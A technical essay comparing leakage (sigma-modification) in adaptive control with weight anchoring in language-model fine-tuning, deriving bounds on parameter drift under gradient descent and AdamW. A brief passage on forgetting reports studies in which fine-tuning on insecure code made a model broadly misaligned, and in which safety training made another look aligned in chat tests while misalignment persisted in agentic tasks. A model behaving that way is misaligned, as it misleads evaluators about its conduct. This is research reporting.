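# Weight anchoring in neural network fine-tuning compared with leakage in adaptive control

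## Parameter drift in adaptive control and forgetting in fine-tuning

Adaptive control is the engineering of controllers that adjust their own parameters while they run. It grew out of work in the 1950s on autopilots for high-performance aircraft, which fly in conditions too varied for one fixed setting. When a controller adjusts its parameters using noisy measurements, the parameters can drift far from sensible values over a long run. A standard remedy is leakage, or sigma-modification, which adds a term to the update rule that continually pulls the parameters back toward nominal values.

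People who train neural networks use nearly the same method. Developers often take a network trained on a large body of data and train it further on a smaller one. To preserve what the network learned first, they can add a penalty that pulls its weights (its adjustable parameters) toward earlier values, called the reference weights, θ_ref. This technique is called weight anchoring. L2-SP, a common form, penalizes the squared distance from the pretrained weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) also penalizes squared distance, but scales each weight's penalty in proportion to its estimated importance for the earlier task.

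Leakage guarantees that drifting parameters stay bounded in adaptive control. Since weight anchoring is similar, does a pull toward pretrained weights also guarantee that a model's behavior stays bounded?

### The adaptive law and what the data determine

An adaptive controller contains a model of the machine, which engineers call the plant. The model has a vector of unknown parameters, θ. At each time step k it combines recent measurements, collected in a vector φ_k, into a predicted output θ_kᵀφ_k. The output error is the prediction minus the measured output, e_k = θ_kᵀφ_k − y_k. The adaptive law is the rule that turns this error into a new estimate, and in its simplest form it is gradient descent on half the squared error:

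θ_{k+1} = θ_k − γ e_k φ_k

Here γ is a positive step size. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) gives the continuous-time version of this rule. The updates continue while the system operates, and the controller computes each command from the latest estimate. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019) compares the rule with the one that trains neural networks. Both subtract a step size times the gradient of a loss from the parameters. However, network training mostly runs on stored data, where a failed run does little harm, while an adaptive law acts on a physical machine.

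The output error can be small even when the parameter estimate is poor. If θ* is the true parameter vector and there is no noise, then e = (θ − θ*)ᵀφ, which is zero whenever the parameter error is perpendicular to φ. A single measurement therefore constrains θ in only one direction. Determining all of θ requires φ to point in enough different directions over time, a condition called persistent excitation. Formally, there must be a window length T and a number α > 0 such that the sum of φφᵀ over every window of length T is at least α times the identity matrix.

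Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning*, give a two-signal case that fails the persistent excitation condition. If φ(t) = (sin t, −sin t), the output is (θ₁ − θ₂) sin t, so even an indefinitely long experiment can determine only the difference of the two parameters, not their sum. The controller may still work perfectly well. Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that tracking a target does not require persistent excitation, which is partly why engineers often run systems without it.

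### Drift along a line of equally good values

Parameter drift is slow movement of the parameter estimate, driven by noise or disturbance, in directions that the data do not determine. Hovd and Bitmead, in *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift*, show it with a two-parameter example. Their plant has the transfer function b/(z + a), so each output equals b times the previous input minus a times the previous output. The true values of a and b are both 0.7. The input is a unit step, which jumps to 1 and stays there.

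Once the output has settled under a constant input, the data determine only the steady-state gain, b/(1 + a), which here is 0.7/1.7, or about 0.41. Every pair (a, b) on the line b = 0.41(1 + a) gives that gain, so all of these pairs fit the data equally well. Hovd and Bitmead added white noise to the measurements and started the estimate at a = 2, b = 6. The estimate moved quickly to the line and then began to drift, staying close to the line.

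Each update moves the estimate parallel to φ. With exact measurements, φ is perpendicular to the line, so the estimate moves toward or away from the line but never along it. Noise in the measured output tilts φ slightly, which adds a small random step along the line to each update. Later updates correct errors across the line because those errors produce an output error, but the random steps along the line produce none, so they add up.

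For a time the drift does no harm. In a second simulation, Hovd and Bitmead used a plant with five unknown parameters and a reference signal rich enough to identify only four of them. The estimates drifted over roughly two million samples, but the control was about as good as in a run with the drift suppressed.

Parameter drift does harm when the input changes. Suppose the estimate in the first example has reached a = 0, b = 0.41, and the input starts to alternate between +1 and −1. The true plant responds with an amplitude of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, while the model predicts 0.41. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, describes the estimator as "blind" to parameter drift until the excitation changes direction or size, at which point the error jumps. Engineers call this bursting, a sudden, short spell of large errors in a system that had been running well.

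Drift can also cause a burst through the controller itself, with no outside change. On the line in the example, b falls to zero as a approaches −1. In a model with b = 0, the input has no effect, and a control formula that divides by the estimate of b issues enormous commands as the estimate nears zero. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a related mechanism in a first-order plant, where the closed loop multiplies each output by a factor that depends on a drifting parameter. Deviations die away while the factor lies between −1 and 1, but the output oscillates if drift carries the factor to −1. Hovd and Bitmead point out that the violent signals of a burst are usually informative, so the estimate returns to reasonable values and the drift starts again.

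Parameter drift also occurs in physical experiments. In *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (Paredes Salazar and Goel, 2026), an adaptive controller suppressed the vibration at the tip of a half-metre aluminium beam shaken at 20 hertz. This removed most of the signal the controller was learning from. When adaptation continued, the parameters drifted and the vibration suppression got worse. Freezing the parameters once the vibration had stayed small for a while prevented this. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) warns that the weights of neural network controllers can also drift to very large values without persistent excitation.

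Leakage counters drift by adding −σ(θ − θ_ref) to the adaptive law, where σ sets the strength of the pull toward θ_ref. This term provides a restoring force even in directions where the data supply none. However, as Hovd and Bitmead note, it also biases the parameters toward θ_ref in the directions that the data do determine.

### Fine-tuning and forgetting

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Developers first pretrain it on a broad collection of text, then fine-tune it on a narrower set of examples to teach it a task, a style or a rule of conduct. Both stages use gradient descent on prediction error. The fine-tuning data resemble the step input in Hovd and Bitmead's example in that they exercise only part of what the model can do.

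Fine-tuning can update all of a model's weights, but LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps them fixed and trains an addition to them that has far fewer parameters. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA with rank 8 trains two thin matrices with about 65,000 numbers in total, and the model uses the sum of the original matrix and their product. The rank limits the form of this addition but not its size, so keeping the original weights fixed does not anchor the sum to them.

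A model forgets when later training makes it lose knowledge or behavior it had before. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, measured forgetting as the rise in a model's average prediction loss on text from domains outside the new training data. They trained Pythia-410M, a small open language model, on one new domain at a time. The loss on other domains rose by 0.043 nats per token after training on mathematics, 0.080 after code, and 0.657 after Korean. The increase after Korean means that the model gave the correct next token about half the probability it had given before, on a geometric average.

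Much of the forgetting that Han and colleagues found has a different cause from parameter drift. Freezing a group of output weights, mostly those of tokens that the new data rarely contained, removed between 31 and 51 percent of the forgetting in five of the six settings where they tested it. Whenever such a token fails to appear, the gradient pushes its output weights in the direction that makes the token less likely. Each push is tiny, but the pushes agree in sign, and the optimizer Adam, which rescales gradients by their recent size, turns them into steps of nearly full length. The data therefore pushes these weights steadily, whereas the estimate in the control example wandered because nothing pushed on it. LoRA does not remove this problem either. When Han and colleagues let the output layer train freely alongside LoRA, forgetting grew 23-fold in one model and 16-fold in another.

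Parameters also drift, in the control engineer's sense, during fine-tuning. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sentences that avoided some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules, but their internal representations of those rules decayed much later, after a time that scaled with the inverse square of the learning rate. A random walk scales the same way, because n random steps of size η move a parameter a distance of about η√n, so halving the step size quadruples the time needed to cover a given distance.

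The experiment also shows why "the model changed" is too vague for a guarantee. Behavioral change means a change in a model's outputs on specified inputs, measured by output probabilities, error rates or refusal rates. A shift in internal representations that does not affect those outputs does not count, though it may matter later.

The words "on stated inputs" matter because fine-tuning can have effects far from its subject. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several cases. Fine-tuning on insecure code made one model misaligned on questions unrelated to code, meaning that its answers ran against its developers' intentions. Dickson's 2025 test of nine open models found a small effect. With the fine-tuning, 0.68 percent of answers were misaligned, against 0.07 percent without it, and the rate doubled when the request called for a structured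 data format. In another case, further safety training made a model look aligned in chat-style tests, but the misalignment persisted in tasks where the model acted as an agent. A bound on behavioral change that has been checked only on chat questions therefore can't be assumed to hold for other inputs.

### Two claims inside one question

Guaranteeing that a pull toward the pretrained weights bounds a model's behavior requires two claims. The first is that the pull keeps the distance between θ and θ_ref below a known number throughout training. The second is that a model within that distance of θ_ref gives outputs, on the inputs that matter, that differ from the original model's by no more than a stated amount. Leakage theory addresses the first claim, but the bound on distance must also be small enough for the second to hold.

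In the two-parameter plant, parameter estimates equally far from the true values can predict very different responses. The point a = 0, b = 0.41 is about 0.76 from the true values, a = b = 0.7, and gives the correct steady-state gain for a constant input. The point a = 0.99, b = 0 is the same distance away in the direction across the line, but its gain is zero, so the model predicts no response to any constant input. One bound on the parameters admits both points. The first point is harmless only for the constant input, as the alternating input showed.

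In adaptive control, Tsakalis proved that confining the parameter estimates to a bounded set does not rule out bursting without persistent excitation. For a broad class of algorithms, an arbitrarily small disturbance combined with an unlucky input sequence can produce errors roughly equal to the largest input size times the greatest distance from the true parameters to any point in the set. Cao and colleagues note that bursting can occur with or without sigma-modification. Hovd and Bitmead write that sufficiently strong leakage can eliminate bursting. This is compatible with the other results if the leakage is strong enough to confine the estimates to a small region around a reasonable reference, since the worst burst shrinks with the region.

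For the linear models in these proofs, bounding the parameters also bounds the output error if the inputs are bounded, and the size of the input limits how much a given parameter change can alter the output. A neural network's outputs depend on its weights through many nonlinear layers, so the effect of a weight change varies with the input, the direction of the change and the current weights.

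## What leakage guarantees and on what conditions

The first adaptive controllers adjusted their parameters by rules of thumb, and nobody had proved that the parameters would stay bounded. In 1967 an X-15 aircraft crashed while flying with such a controller. *Regret Analysis* (Gibson and Acharya, 2025) describes the decades of work on robustness that followed. By the end of the 1970s engineers had stability proofs, but these assumed no disturbances and a model with the same structure as the plant. *A New Leakage Term in the Adaptive Law* (Blažič, Matko and Škrjanc, 2008) recounts how Rohrs and colleagues then showed that a fairly slight violation of these assumptions could make the system unstable.

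Ioannou and Kokotovic developed leakage in the early 1980s as a remedy for instability in adaptive systems. In *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (1984), they analyzed five ways an adaptive system can become unstable, including parameter drift, and gave conditions under which a modified controller avoids all five. Riedle, Cyr and Kokotovic, in *Disturbance instabilities in an adaptive system* (1984), credited the σ-modification to Ioannou. They showed that a disturbance that is constant except for occasional switches in value can force the parameters of a simple adaptive system toward infinity, and that leakage counteracts this.

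### A bound on the parameter error

The guarantee is easiest to prove for a controller with one unknown parameter that adapts continuously. With the same symbols as before, the output error is e = (θ − θ*)φ + d, where the new term d is a disturbance whose size never exceeds D. The adaptive law with leakage is

θ′ = −γ[φe + σ(θ − θ_ref)]

where the prime denotes a rate of change over time. The first term in the brackets is the gradient term, and the second is the leakage term.

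Two abbreviations shorten the algebra. Let z = θ − θ* be the parameter error, and let r = θ* − θ_ref be the distance from the reference value to the true one. Since θ* is constant, z changes at the same rate as θ. Also, θ − θ_ref = z + r. Substituting these into the law gives

z′ = −γ[φ²z + φd + σz + σr]

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a nonnegative quantity that measures how far a system is from where it should be, much as energy measures how far a pendulum is from rest. If the function decreases whenever it is above some level, the system must eventually come down to that level, and nobody has to solve the equations of motion to know it. Here a suitable choice is V = z²/(2γ). By the chain rule its rate of change is zz′/γ, so

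V′ = −φ²z² − φzd − σz² − σzr

The terms −φ²z² and −σz² can only reduce V. The other two can have either sign, but the inequality |ab| ≤ a²/2 + b²/2 limits them:

−φzd ≤ φ²z²/2 + D²/2

−σzr ≤ σz²/2 + σr²/2

Adding everything up leaves

V′ ≤ −φ²z²/2 − σz²/2 + D²/2 + σr²/2

The term −φ²z²/2 only helps, so dropping it keeps the inequality true:

V′ ≤ −(σ/2)[z² − (D²/σ + r²)]

V therefore decreases whenever z² is larger than D²/σ + r². This gives an ultimate bound, a size below which the error eventually stays whatever its starting value:

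|θ − θ*|² ≤ D²/σ + |θ* − θ_ref|²

Suppose the disturbance is at most D = 0.1, the leakage strength is σ = 0.01, and the reference value is off by 1. Then D²/σ = 0.01/0.01 = 1, the squared distance is also 1, and the parameter error is ultimately at most √2, about 1.41. The proof also shows that any excess of z² over its bound shrinks at least as fast as e^(−γσt). With γ = 1, the excess halves at least once every 69 time units or so, so weak leakage can take a long time to reduce a large initial error.

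The bound is somewhat loose. Solving the one-parameter equation exactly gives a largest lasting error of about 1.21 in this example, when φ is about 0.04 and the disturbance acts in the worst direction.

The proof works for any input φ, even zero, so the guarantee does not need persistent excitation. The same algebra works for a vector of parameters if φᵀz replaces φz and lengths replace absolute values. The distance |θ* − θ_ref| is then measured across all the parameters together. If each of 100 parameters has a reference value that is off by 1, the distance is 10, and the bound in the example rises from 1.41 to about 10.05.

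### The cost in accuracy

The bias that leakage causes is easy to calculate. Without a disturbance, the estimate stops moving when φ²z + σ(z + r) = 0, which gives

z = −rσ/(φ²+ σ)

So the estimate settles between the true value and the reference value, and its distance from the true value is a fraction σ/(φ² + σ) of the distance between the two. With σ = 0.01, that fraction is about 1 percent at φ = 1 but 50 percent at φ = 0.1.

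The table gives the final parameter error for several constant values of φ, with γ positive, σ = 0.01 and the reference value off by 1. In the cases with a disturbance, it is a constant 0.1 in the direction that increases the error most.

| Input φ | No leakage, disturbance | Leakage, no disturbance | Leakage and disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
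| 0.01 | 10 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

At φ = 1, leakage makes the estimate slightly worse. At φ = 0.1, it does not change the worst-case error, and at smaller φ it prevents errors that would otherwise grow in proportion to 1/φ. Leakage is therefore most useful when the data contain little information about the parameter, but the estimate then depends mostly on the reference value.

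Blažič and colleagues attribute the jump from 1 to 50 percent to how the two terms of the law scale. If every signal shrinks by a factor of ten, the gradient term shrinks by a factor of a hundred while the leakage term stays the same. When the input vanishes, only leakage remains, and the estimate moves back to the reference value. They call this "forgetting", meaning that the controller loses what it has learned because nothing in the current data supports it.

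They proposed making the leakage strength proportional to φ², so that both terms scale together. In the one-parameter example, the bias is then about 1 percent at every nonzero φ, and adaptation stops when the input does. But leakage also fades when signals are small, which is when drift is worst. With a disturbance of 0.1 and φ = 0.001, the error would again be close to 100. Blažič and colleagues therefore added a second leakage term, proportional to |φ|, which fades more slowly.

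Narendra and Annaswamy (1987) proposed another variant, the e-modification, in *A new adaptive law for robust adaptation without persistent excitation*. It makes the leakage proportional to the size of the output error, so the leakage weakens as the error shrinks. If there are no disturbances and excitation is persistent, the estimate converges exponentially to the true parameters, whereas constant leakage leaves a bias.

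Engineers can also switch leakage off while the estimate is in an acceptable region. In *Robust Adaptive Control* (1984), Ioannou applied leakage only when the size of the parameter vector exceeded a chosen limit. This removes the bias if the true parameters lie inside the limit, but the designer must know roughly how large they are. Gibson and Acharya likewise assume, in their proof for a switched law, that the true parameter lies in a known bounded set.

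### Bounding the plant as well as the parameters

The proof so far takes φ as given. If φ never exceeds 10 in size, a parameter error of 1.41 can produce an output error of at most 14.1 plus the disturbance. But in a control loop, φ contains measurements of the plant, and the plant responds to commands that depend on θ. A poor estimate can make the plant's signals grow, so the designer cannot assume that φ is bounded. Gibson and Acharya identify this as a main difference between adaptive control and online learning, where researchers usually assume that inputs are bounded because they do not depend on the learner's parameters.

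Karafyllis and Krstic (2024), in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*, show how one proof can cover both the plant and the parameters. Their plant is

y′ = θ*y + u + d

Here y is the plant's state, which the controller should hold at zero, and u is the command. If θ* is positive, the plant is unstable, because y grows by itself when u is zero. The controller and its adaptive law are

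u = −cy − θy − qy³

θ′ = Γy² − σθ

The term −θy is meant to cancel the plant's unknown θ*y, −cy adds a margin of stability, and −qy³ adds damping when y is large. The constant Γ is the adaptation gain. The reference value is zero, and σ is not multiplied by Γ here.

Substituting the command into the plant equation gives y′ = −cy − zy − qy³ + d, where z = θ − θ* as before. Karafyllis and Krstic then use a Lyapunov function that includes both the state and the parameter error:

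V = y²/2 + z²/(2Γ)

When they differentiate V, the plant contributes a term −zy². This is the dangerous term, since a negative z makes it positive and feeds growth in y. The adaptive law contributes +zy², which cancels it exactly. The remaining terms yield to the same kind of inequality as in the one-parameter proof, and the result is

V′ ≤ −min(c, σ)V + σθ*²/(2Γ) + d²/(2c)

V must therefore settle at or below the sum of the last two terms, with d² at its largest value, divided by min(c, σ). Because V includes y²/2, this limits the plant's state as well as the parameter error. One of their simulations uses θ* = 3, c = 1, Γ = 10, σ = q = 0.5, and a disturbance that swings between −2 and 2. With these values, V is ultimately at most 4.45, so |y| is at most about 3.0 and the parameter error at most about 9.4. Without the disturbance, the limits on |y| and the parameter error are 0.95 and 3.

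This argument depends on the term in z², which comes from leakage. If σ = 0, the inequality still has a negative term in y², but nothing reduces V when z is large and y is small. The estimate can then never fall, because Γy² is never negative. In a simulation with the same sine-wave disturbance and no leakage, Karafyllis and Krstic found that the estimate kept rising and the commands slowly grew. Without a disturbance, the same controller brought y to zero and the estimate stopped rising.

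Leakage in control bounds behavior as well as parameters because of this shared Lyapunov function. The terms cancel because engineers choose the adaptive law to fit the plant equation, so that a parameter error's effect on the plant appears in the adaptive law with the opposite sign. A method that only pulls parameters toward reference values is not matched in this way to the system those parameters affect, so bounding that system's behavior requires a separate argument.

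The bounds from such proofs are usually conservative, because each inequality loosens them. Yang, Yucelen and colleagues developed a numerical tool for aircraft-style adaptive controllers with σ-modification. It treats the tracking error and the parameter error as one system, as Karafyllis and Krstic do, and computes less conservative estimates of the ultimate bound on the tracking error.

### Conditions of the guarantee

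The proofs depend on assumptions about the plant, the disturbance and the update. The most important is linear parameterization, meaning that the prediction is a weighted sum with the parameters as weights. It makes the gradient term contribute −φ²z² to V′. This contribution is never positive, so apart from the effect of the disturbance, learning from data never moves the estimate away from the true value.

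In a nonlinear model, however, gradient descent can move the estimate away from the true value. Suppose the prediction is sin θ, the true value is θ* = 0 and the current estimate is θ = 2. The prediction is too high by 0.91, and the sine has a slope of −0.42 at that point, so gradient descent increases θ toward π, where the sine is also zero. Leakage might still keep the estimate bounded, but the proof above no longer applies because the gradient term can increase V.

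The proofs also assume that a constant true parameter vector exists. If the true values change over time, V′ gains a term that depends on how fast they change, which makes the bound larger. If no parameter vector describes the plant, the designer has to pick the best available θ* and count the remaining mismatch as part of d.

That is harmless only if the mismatch is bounded in advance. Real plants have fast dynamics that the model leaves out, such as the bending of an airframe or a lag in a motor, and the errors these cause grow with the plant's signals. Ioannou and Kokotovic's 1984 result for this case is therefore weaker. Their modified controller keeps the system bounded only if it starts inside a certain region, and its errors then converge to a much smaller set. The region is large, and it expands to cover every starting point as the omitted dynamics become infinitely fast. For linear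 plants with stable unmodeled dynamics, Ioannou's switched version guarantees boundedness from any bounded starting point.

Unmodeled dynamics can also set a minimum for the leakage. The proof by Blažič and colleagues gives a guarantee only when the leakage is stronger than a threshold that depends on the size of those dynamics.

Updates in discrete steps need a further condition, because a step that is too long can overshoot. Ignoring leakage and disturbance, one gradient step on a single measurement multiplies the parameter error by 1 − γφ². With γ = 0.1 and φ = 1 this factor is 0.9, but with φ = 10 it is −9, so each step makes the error nine times larger. Gibson and Acharya prevent this by dividing the step size by m + φᵀφ, where m is a positive constant, which shortens the step when the measurements are large. For regression with a bounded disturbance and switched leakage, they prove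 that every signal stays bounded. If there is no disturbance, the predictions converge to the correct outputs even without leakage, though the parameters may never converge to the true values.

### An unknown bound and a lasting offset

Calculating the ultimate bound requires knowing D and |θ* − θ_ref|, the distance from θ_ref to the unknown θ*. Leakage has the advantage of working without this knowledge. Karafyllis and Krstic (2025), in *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients*, point out that among the standard ways to make an adaptive law robust, only σ-modification does not need a known bound on the parameter. Projection, which stops the estimate at the edge of a chosen set, needs such a bound. A deadzone, which halts adaptation while the error is small, gives only local robustness when used alone. But a designer who uses leakage without knowing how large θ* might be can tell only that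 an ultimate bound exists and cannot calculate it.

The dependence on θ* is more than an artifact of a cautious proof. In Karafyllis and Krstic's closed loop with θ* larger than c, the system has resting points away from zero, at

y = ±√[σ(θ* − c)/(Γ + σq)]

With their simulation values this is about ±0.31, and the estimate settles near 1.95 although the true value is 3. The calculation includes no disturbance, and without leakage the controller would have brought y to zero. Leakage prevents this because it constantly pulls the estimate toward zero. For the estimate to settle, the Γy² term in the adaptive law must balance that pull, which requires a nonzero y.

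Increasing Γ or decreasing σ reduces this offset, but a smaller σ also weakens protection against drift. In the one-parameter bound, the disturbance contributes D²/σ to the squared error, so cutting σ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises that contribution tenfold. Karafyllis and Krstic's newer scheme avoids the trade-off by combining a deadzone with strong nonlinear damping and a gain that only increases. It brings the plant's state to a level the designer chooses, even if the parameters and the disturbance have no known bounds.

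### Bursts inside the bound

An ultimate bound limits the size of the error but allows any error below that limit, including sudden ones. Hsu and Costa found that bursts can occur in continuous-time adaptive systems with σ-modification, and concluded that some earlier published results needed revision (*Bursting Phenomena in Continuous Adaptive with a Forgetting Factor*, 1986). They later showed that leakage alone can cause the bursts (*Bursting phenomena in continuous-time adaptive systems with a σ-modification*, 1987).

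This finding fills a gap left by Tsakalis's proof that arbitrarily small disturbances can cause bursts. The proof covers algorithms that recover the true parameters when the input is rich and there is no noise. Constant leakage biases the parameter estimates even under those conditions, so the proof does not settle whether a controller with leakage can burst.

Leakage can cause a burst, as it does in Karafyllis and Krstic's plant. With θ* = 3 and c = 1, the loop is stable near y = 0 only while the estimate θ is above 2. Suppose the system starts at the correct estimate, θ = 3, with y = 0.001 and no disturbance. Because y is so small, the data hardly affect θ, and leakage pulls it toward zero. After about 0.8 time units, θ falls below 2 and y begins to grow, at first too little to notice. About five time units after the start, y reaches 0.1, and θ has fallen to about 0.3. Then y rises sharply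 to about 0.6, the large signal drives θ back above 2, and y falls again. Smaller swings follow until the system settles at the offset of 0.31.

The state never exceeds the ultimate bound of 0.95 during this episode, so the guarantee holds throughout. The controller would have looked nearly perfect to an operator who watched only the first five time units. *The dynamics of bursting in simple adaptive feedback systems with leakage* (Rey, Bitmead and Johnson, 1991) reports bursting in model reference adaptive control, echo cancellation and a type of time-series predictor, in each case when the input was not persistently exciting. The paper explains bursting as an oscillation of the adaptive system, which fits the rise and fall of θ in this example.

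Whether the burst occurs depends on the reference value toward which leakage pulls the estimate. In the example that value is zero, and a controller that uses θ = 0 cannot stabilize the plant, but one that uses θ = 2.5 can. If the reference value were 2.5, the same Lyapunov method, with the parameter error measured from θ_ref instead of θ*, would show that without a disturbance y goes to zero and θ goes to 2.5 from any starting point. The estimate would still be wrong by 0.5, but y would have no lasting offset, and a quiet period would no longer make the loop unstable.

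## Writing a weight anchor as leakage and bounding the distance

The natural reference value in fine-tuning is the set of weights from which training starts. The usual practice was to penalize the squared size of the weights, which pulls every weight toward zero and so pulls a pretrained network away from what it has learned. In *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) proposed L2-SP, which instead penalizes the squared distance from the starting point (the "SP" in the name).

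### The gradient of the penalty

With L2-SP, training minimizes

L(θ) + (λ/2)|θ − θ_ref|²

where L is the loss on the fine-tuning data and the bars denote length across all the weights together. The derivative of the penalty with respect to any one weight is λ times that weight's distance from its reference value. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η is therefore

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η[∇L(θ_k) + λ(θ_k − θ_ref)]

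This is the adaptive law with leakage in discrete time. The learning rate η corresponds to γ, and λ to σ. The loss gradient ∇L replaces φe, which is the gradient of half the squared output error.

Gaudio and colleagues point out that σ-modification coincides with the ordinary L2 penalty, where both pull toward zero. Their match extends to any fixed reference. Let δ = θ − θ_ref be the displacement from the reference weights. Subtracting θ_ref from both sides of the update gives

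δ_{k+1} = (1 − ηλ)δ_k − η∇L(θ_k)

which is the rule for a pull toward zero with the origin moved to θ_ref. Each step removes a fraction ηλ of the displacement and then adds whatever the data contribute. If the data contribute nothing, the displacement falls to about 37 percent of its starting value after 1/(ηλ) steps, which is the time constant of the pull. The product ηλ must be small. If it exceeds 2, each pull overshoots the reference by more than the distance it was meant to remove.

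Weight anchoring matches leakage only for the weights that the anchoring penalty covers. Li and colleagues replaced each network's last layer with a randomly initialized one to suit the new task. These weights had no pretrained values, so a separate penalty pulled them toward zero. Luo and colleagues anchored the weight matrices and embeddings of their language models but left out the gains in the normalization layers. A bound on distance does not apply to the weights left out of the anchoring penalty.

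Weight anchoring matches leakage only in the form of the update. The Lyapunov proof for leakage does not carry over to neural networks, because it relies on the prediction being linear in the parameters, and a network's prediction is not. Any bound for a network has to come from some other property of training, such as the size of the updates, the value of the loss or the randomness of the steps.

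### A penalty in the loss and a separate pull

Most developers of language models use Adam or its variant AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves the weight by −ηm/√v. If the anchor is a penalty in the loss, its gradient enters both averages, so Adam rescales the anchor's pull along with the rest of the gradient.

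Suppose two weights are both 0.1 above their reference values and λ is 0.1. The penalty then adds 0.01 to each weight's gradient. The data gradients fluctuate around zero, with a typical size of 1 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second. Adam divides the first weight's gradient by about 1 and the second's by about 0.014, so the average step toward the reference is 0.01η for the first weight and 0.7η for the second, which is 70 times as large.

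If the data gradient of a weight vanishes, only the penalty gradient is left. Adam divides it by its own recent size, so λ cancels and the step is nearly η. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight displaced by 0.02 returns within a few hundred steps whether λ is 0.1 or 0.001. Weights that the data do not determine are the ones that drift, so a strong pull on them may be welcome, but the developer can no longer set its strength by choosing λ.

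Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, analyzed this problem for pulls toward zero. They proved that under plain gradient descent, a penalty in the loss and a direct shrinking of the weights produce identical steps once the coefficients are matched. No coefficient makes the two agree for optimizers that rescale each weight's gradient differently. They therefore applied the shrinking separately from Adam's rescaling, which produced AdamW. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) describes AdamW as the standard optimizer for pretraining language models.

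The same change works for a nonzero reference. Alongside each Adam step, the training program applies

θ ← θ + ηλ(θ_ref − θ)

and every weight moves the same fraction of the way back. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Recall and Learn*, built a pull toward pretrained weights into Adam this way and called the result RecAdam. Luo and colleagues used the rule exactly as written here.

A separate pull does not minimize the L2-SP objective. If Adam's divisor for weight i stayed fixed at s_i, the combined update would stop where the loss gradient equals −λs_i times the displacement. A penalty that weighted each squared displacement in proportion to s_i would give the same stopping point. Loshchilov and Hutter proved this equivalence for a zero reference. The separate pull therefore holds back weights with large gradients more strongly than L2-SP does. Adam's divisors actually change at every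 step, so this description is only approximate.

The effect of a reported λ depends on whether the learning rate multiplies it and whether the pull toward the anchor lasts throughout training. Loshchilov and Hutter's update does not multiply λ by the learning rate, so a value of 0.1 would remove 10 percent of the displacement at every step. The form of AdamW in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) does, so at a learning rate of 0.0001 the same value removes 0.001 percent. Chen and colleagues made their pull fade during training until only the new task remained in the objective. A fading pull cannot support a bound meant to hold at the end of a run.

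### A bound from the size of the updates

The simplest bound on distance requires only a separate pull and a limit on everything else in the update. Write g_k for the rest of the update, so that

δ_{k+1} = (1 − ηλ)δ_k − ηg_k

and suppose that g_k never has length greater than G. With ηλ below 1, the triangle inequality gives

|δ_{k+1}| ≤ (1 − ηλ)|δ_k| + ηG

If |δ_k| is at most G/λ, the right-hand side is at most G/λ − ηG + ηG, which equals G/λ. Training starts at the reference weights, where δ is zero, so the displacement never exceeds G/λ. If training started farther away than that, the excess would shrink by a factor of 1 − ηλ at every step.

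Xie and Li (2024) proved this in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* for a pull toward zero with G = 1. Their result holds for any measure of length that obeys the triangle inequality, and for learning rates that change during training. It makes no assumption about the loss or where the updates come from, so the bound does not need the linear model, the true parameter vector or the bounded disturbance that the proof for leakage required.

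The bound requires a value for G. Plain gradient descent doesn't limit the gradient, so developers often clip it by shrinking any gradient whose length exceeds a threshold. The threshold then serves as G, provided that clipping applies only to the data gradient. If the penalty is in the loss and the program clips the total gradient, clipping also weakens the pull toward the anchor, and the weights can settle wherever the unclipped data gradient balances the full pull, λδ.

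Adam limits each weight's step separately, because m/√v is usually no larger than about 1. When the pull toward the anchor is applied separately from the gradient step, this suggests that each weight stays within 1/λ of its anchor, but the ratio can exceed 1 on single steps. With Adam's default averaging constants, 0.9 for m and 0.999 for v, a sudden gradient after a long run of zeros gives m/√v = 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no sequence of gradients can raise the ratio above about 7.3 with these constants.

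Xie and Li showed that the average step over a long run stays much closer to 1. For the default constants, their bound on each weight is close to 1/λ if ηλ is far below 0.001 and the recent size of the weight's gradients does not vary too much. They tested this on a small two-layer transformer trained on the Penn Treebank, with λ at 1 and 2. The largest weight settled toward 1/λ when the two averaging constants were equal or were 0.9 and 0.95, but exceeded it with the default constants. Their learning rate was about 0.003, so ηλ was above 0.001 and the condition was not met.

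Fine-tuning usually meets the condition easily. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 0.1 as a typical decay value for large language models. With a learning rate of 0.0001, ηλ is 0.00001, a hundredth of the threshold. The time constant is then 100,000 steps, and the limit on each weight's distance from the anchor is about 10, or 73 if every step could be as large as Adam allows.

A limit of 10 is far larger than the changes fine-tuning normally causes. *DARE the Extreme* (2024) reports an average change of 0.017 per weight in a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on two large mathematics datasets, which was much more than in the two other fine-tuned models it was compared with. The limit is almost 600 times that average, so practically every fine-tuned model stays within it, whether or not it was anchored.

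### A bound from the loss

A much tighter bound is available when the anchor is a penalty in the loss and training never makes the penalized loss worse than it was at the start. At θ_ref the penalty is zero, so the penalized loss starts at L(θ_ref). If it never rises above that value, then

L(θ) + (λ/2)|δ|² ≤ L(θ_ref)

Prediction losses such as cross-entropy are never negative. Dropping L(θ) therefore keeps the inequality true, and rearranging gives

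|δ| ≤ √(2L(θ_ref)/λ)

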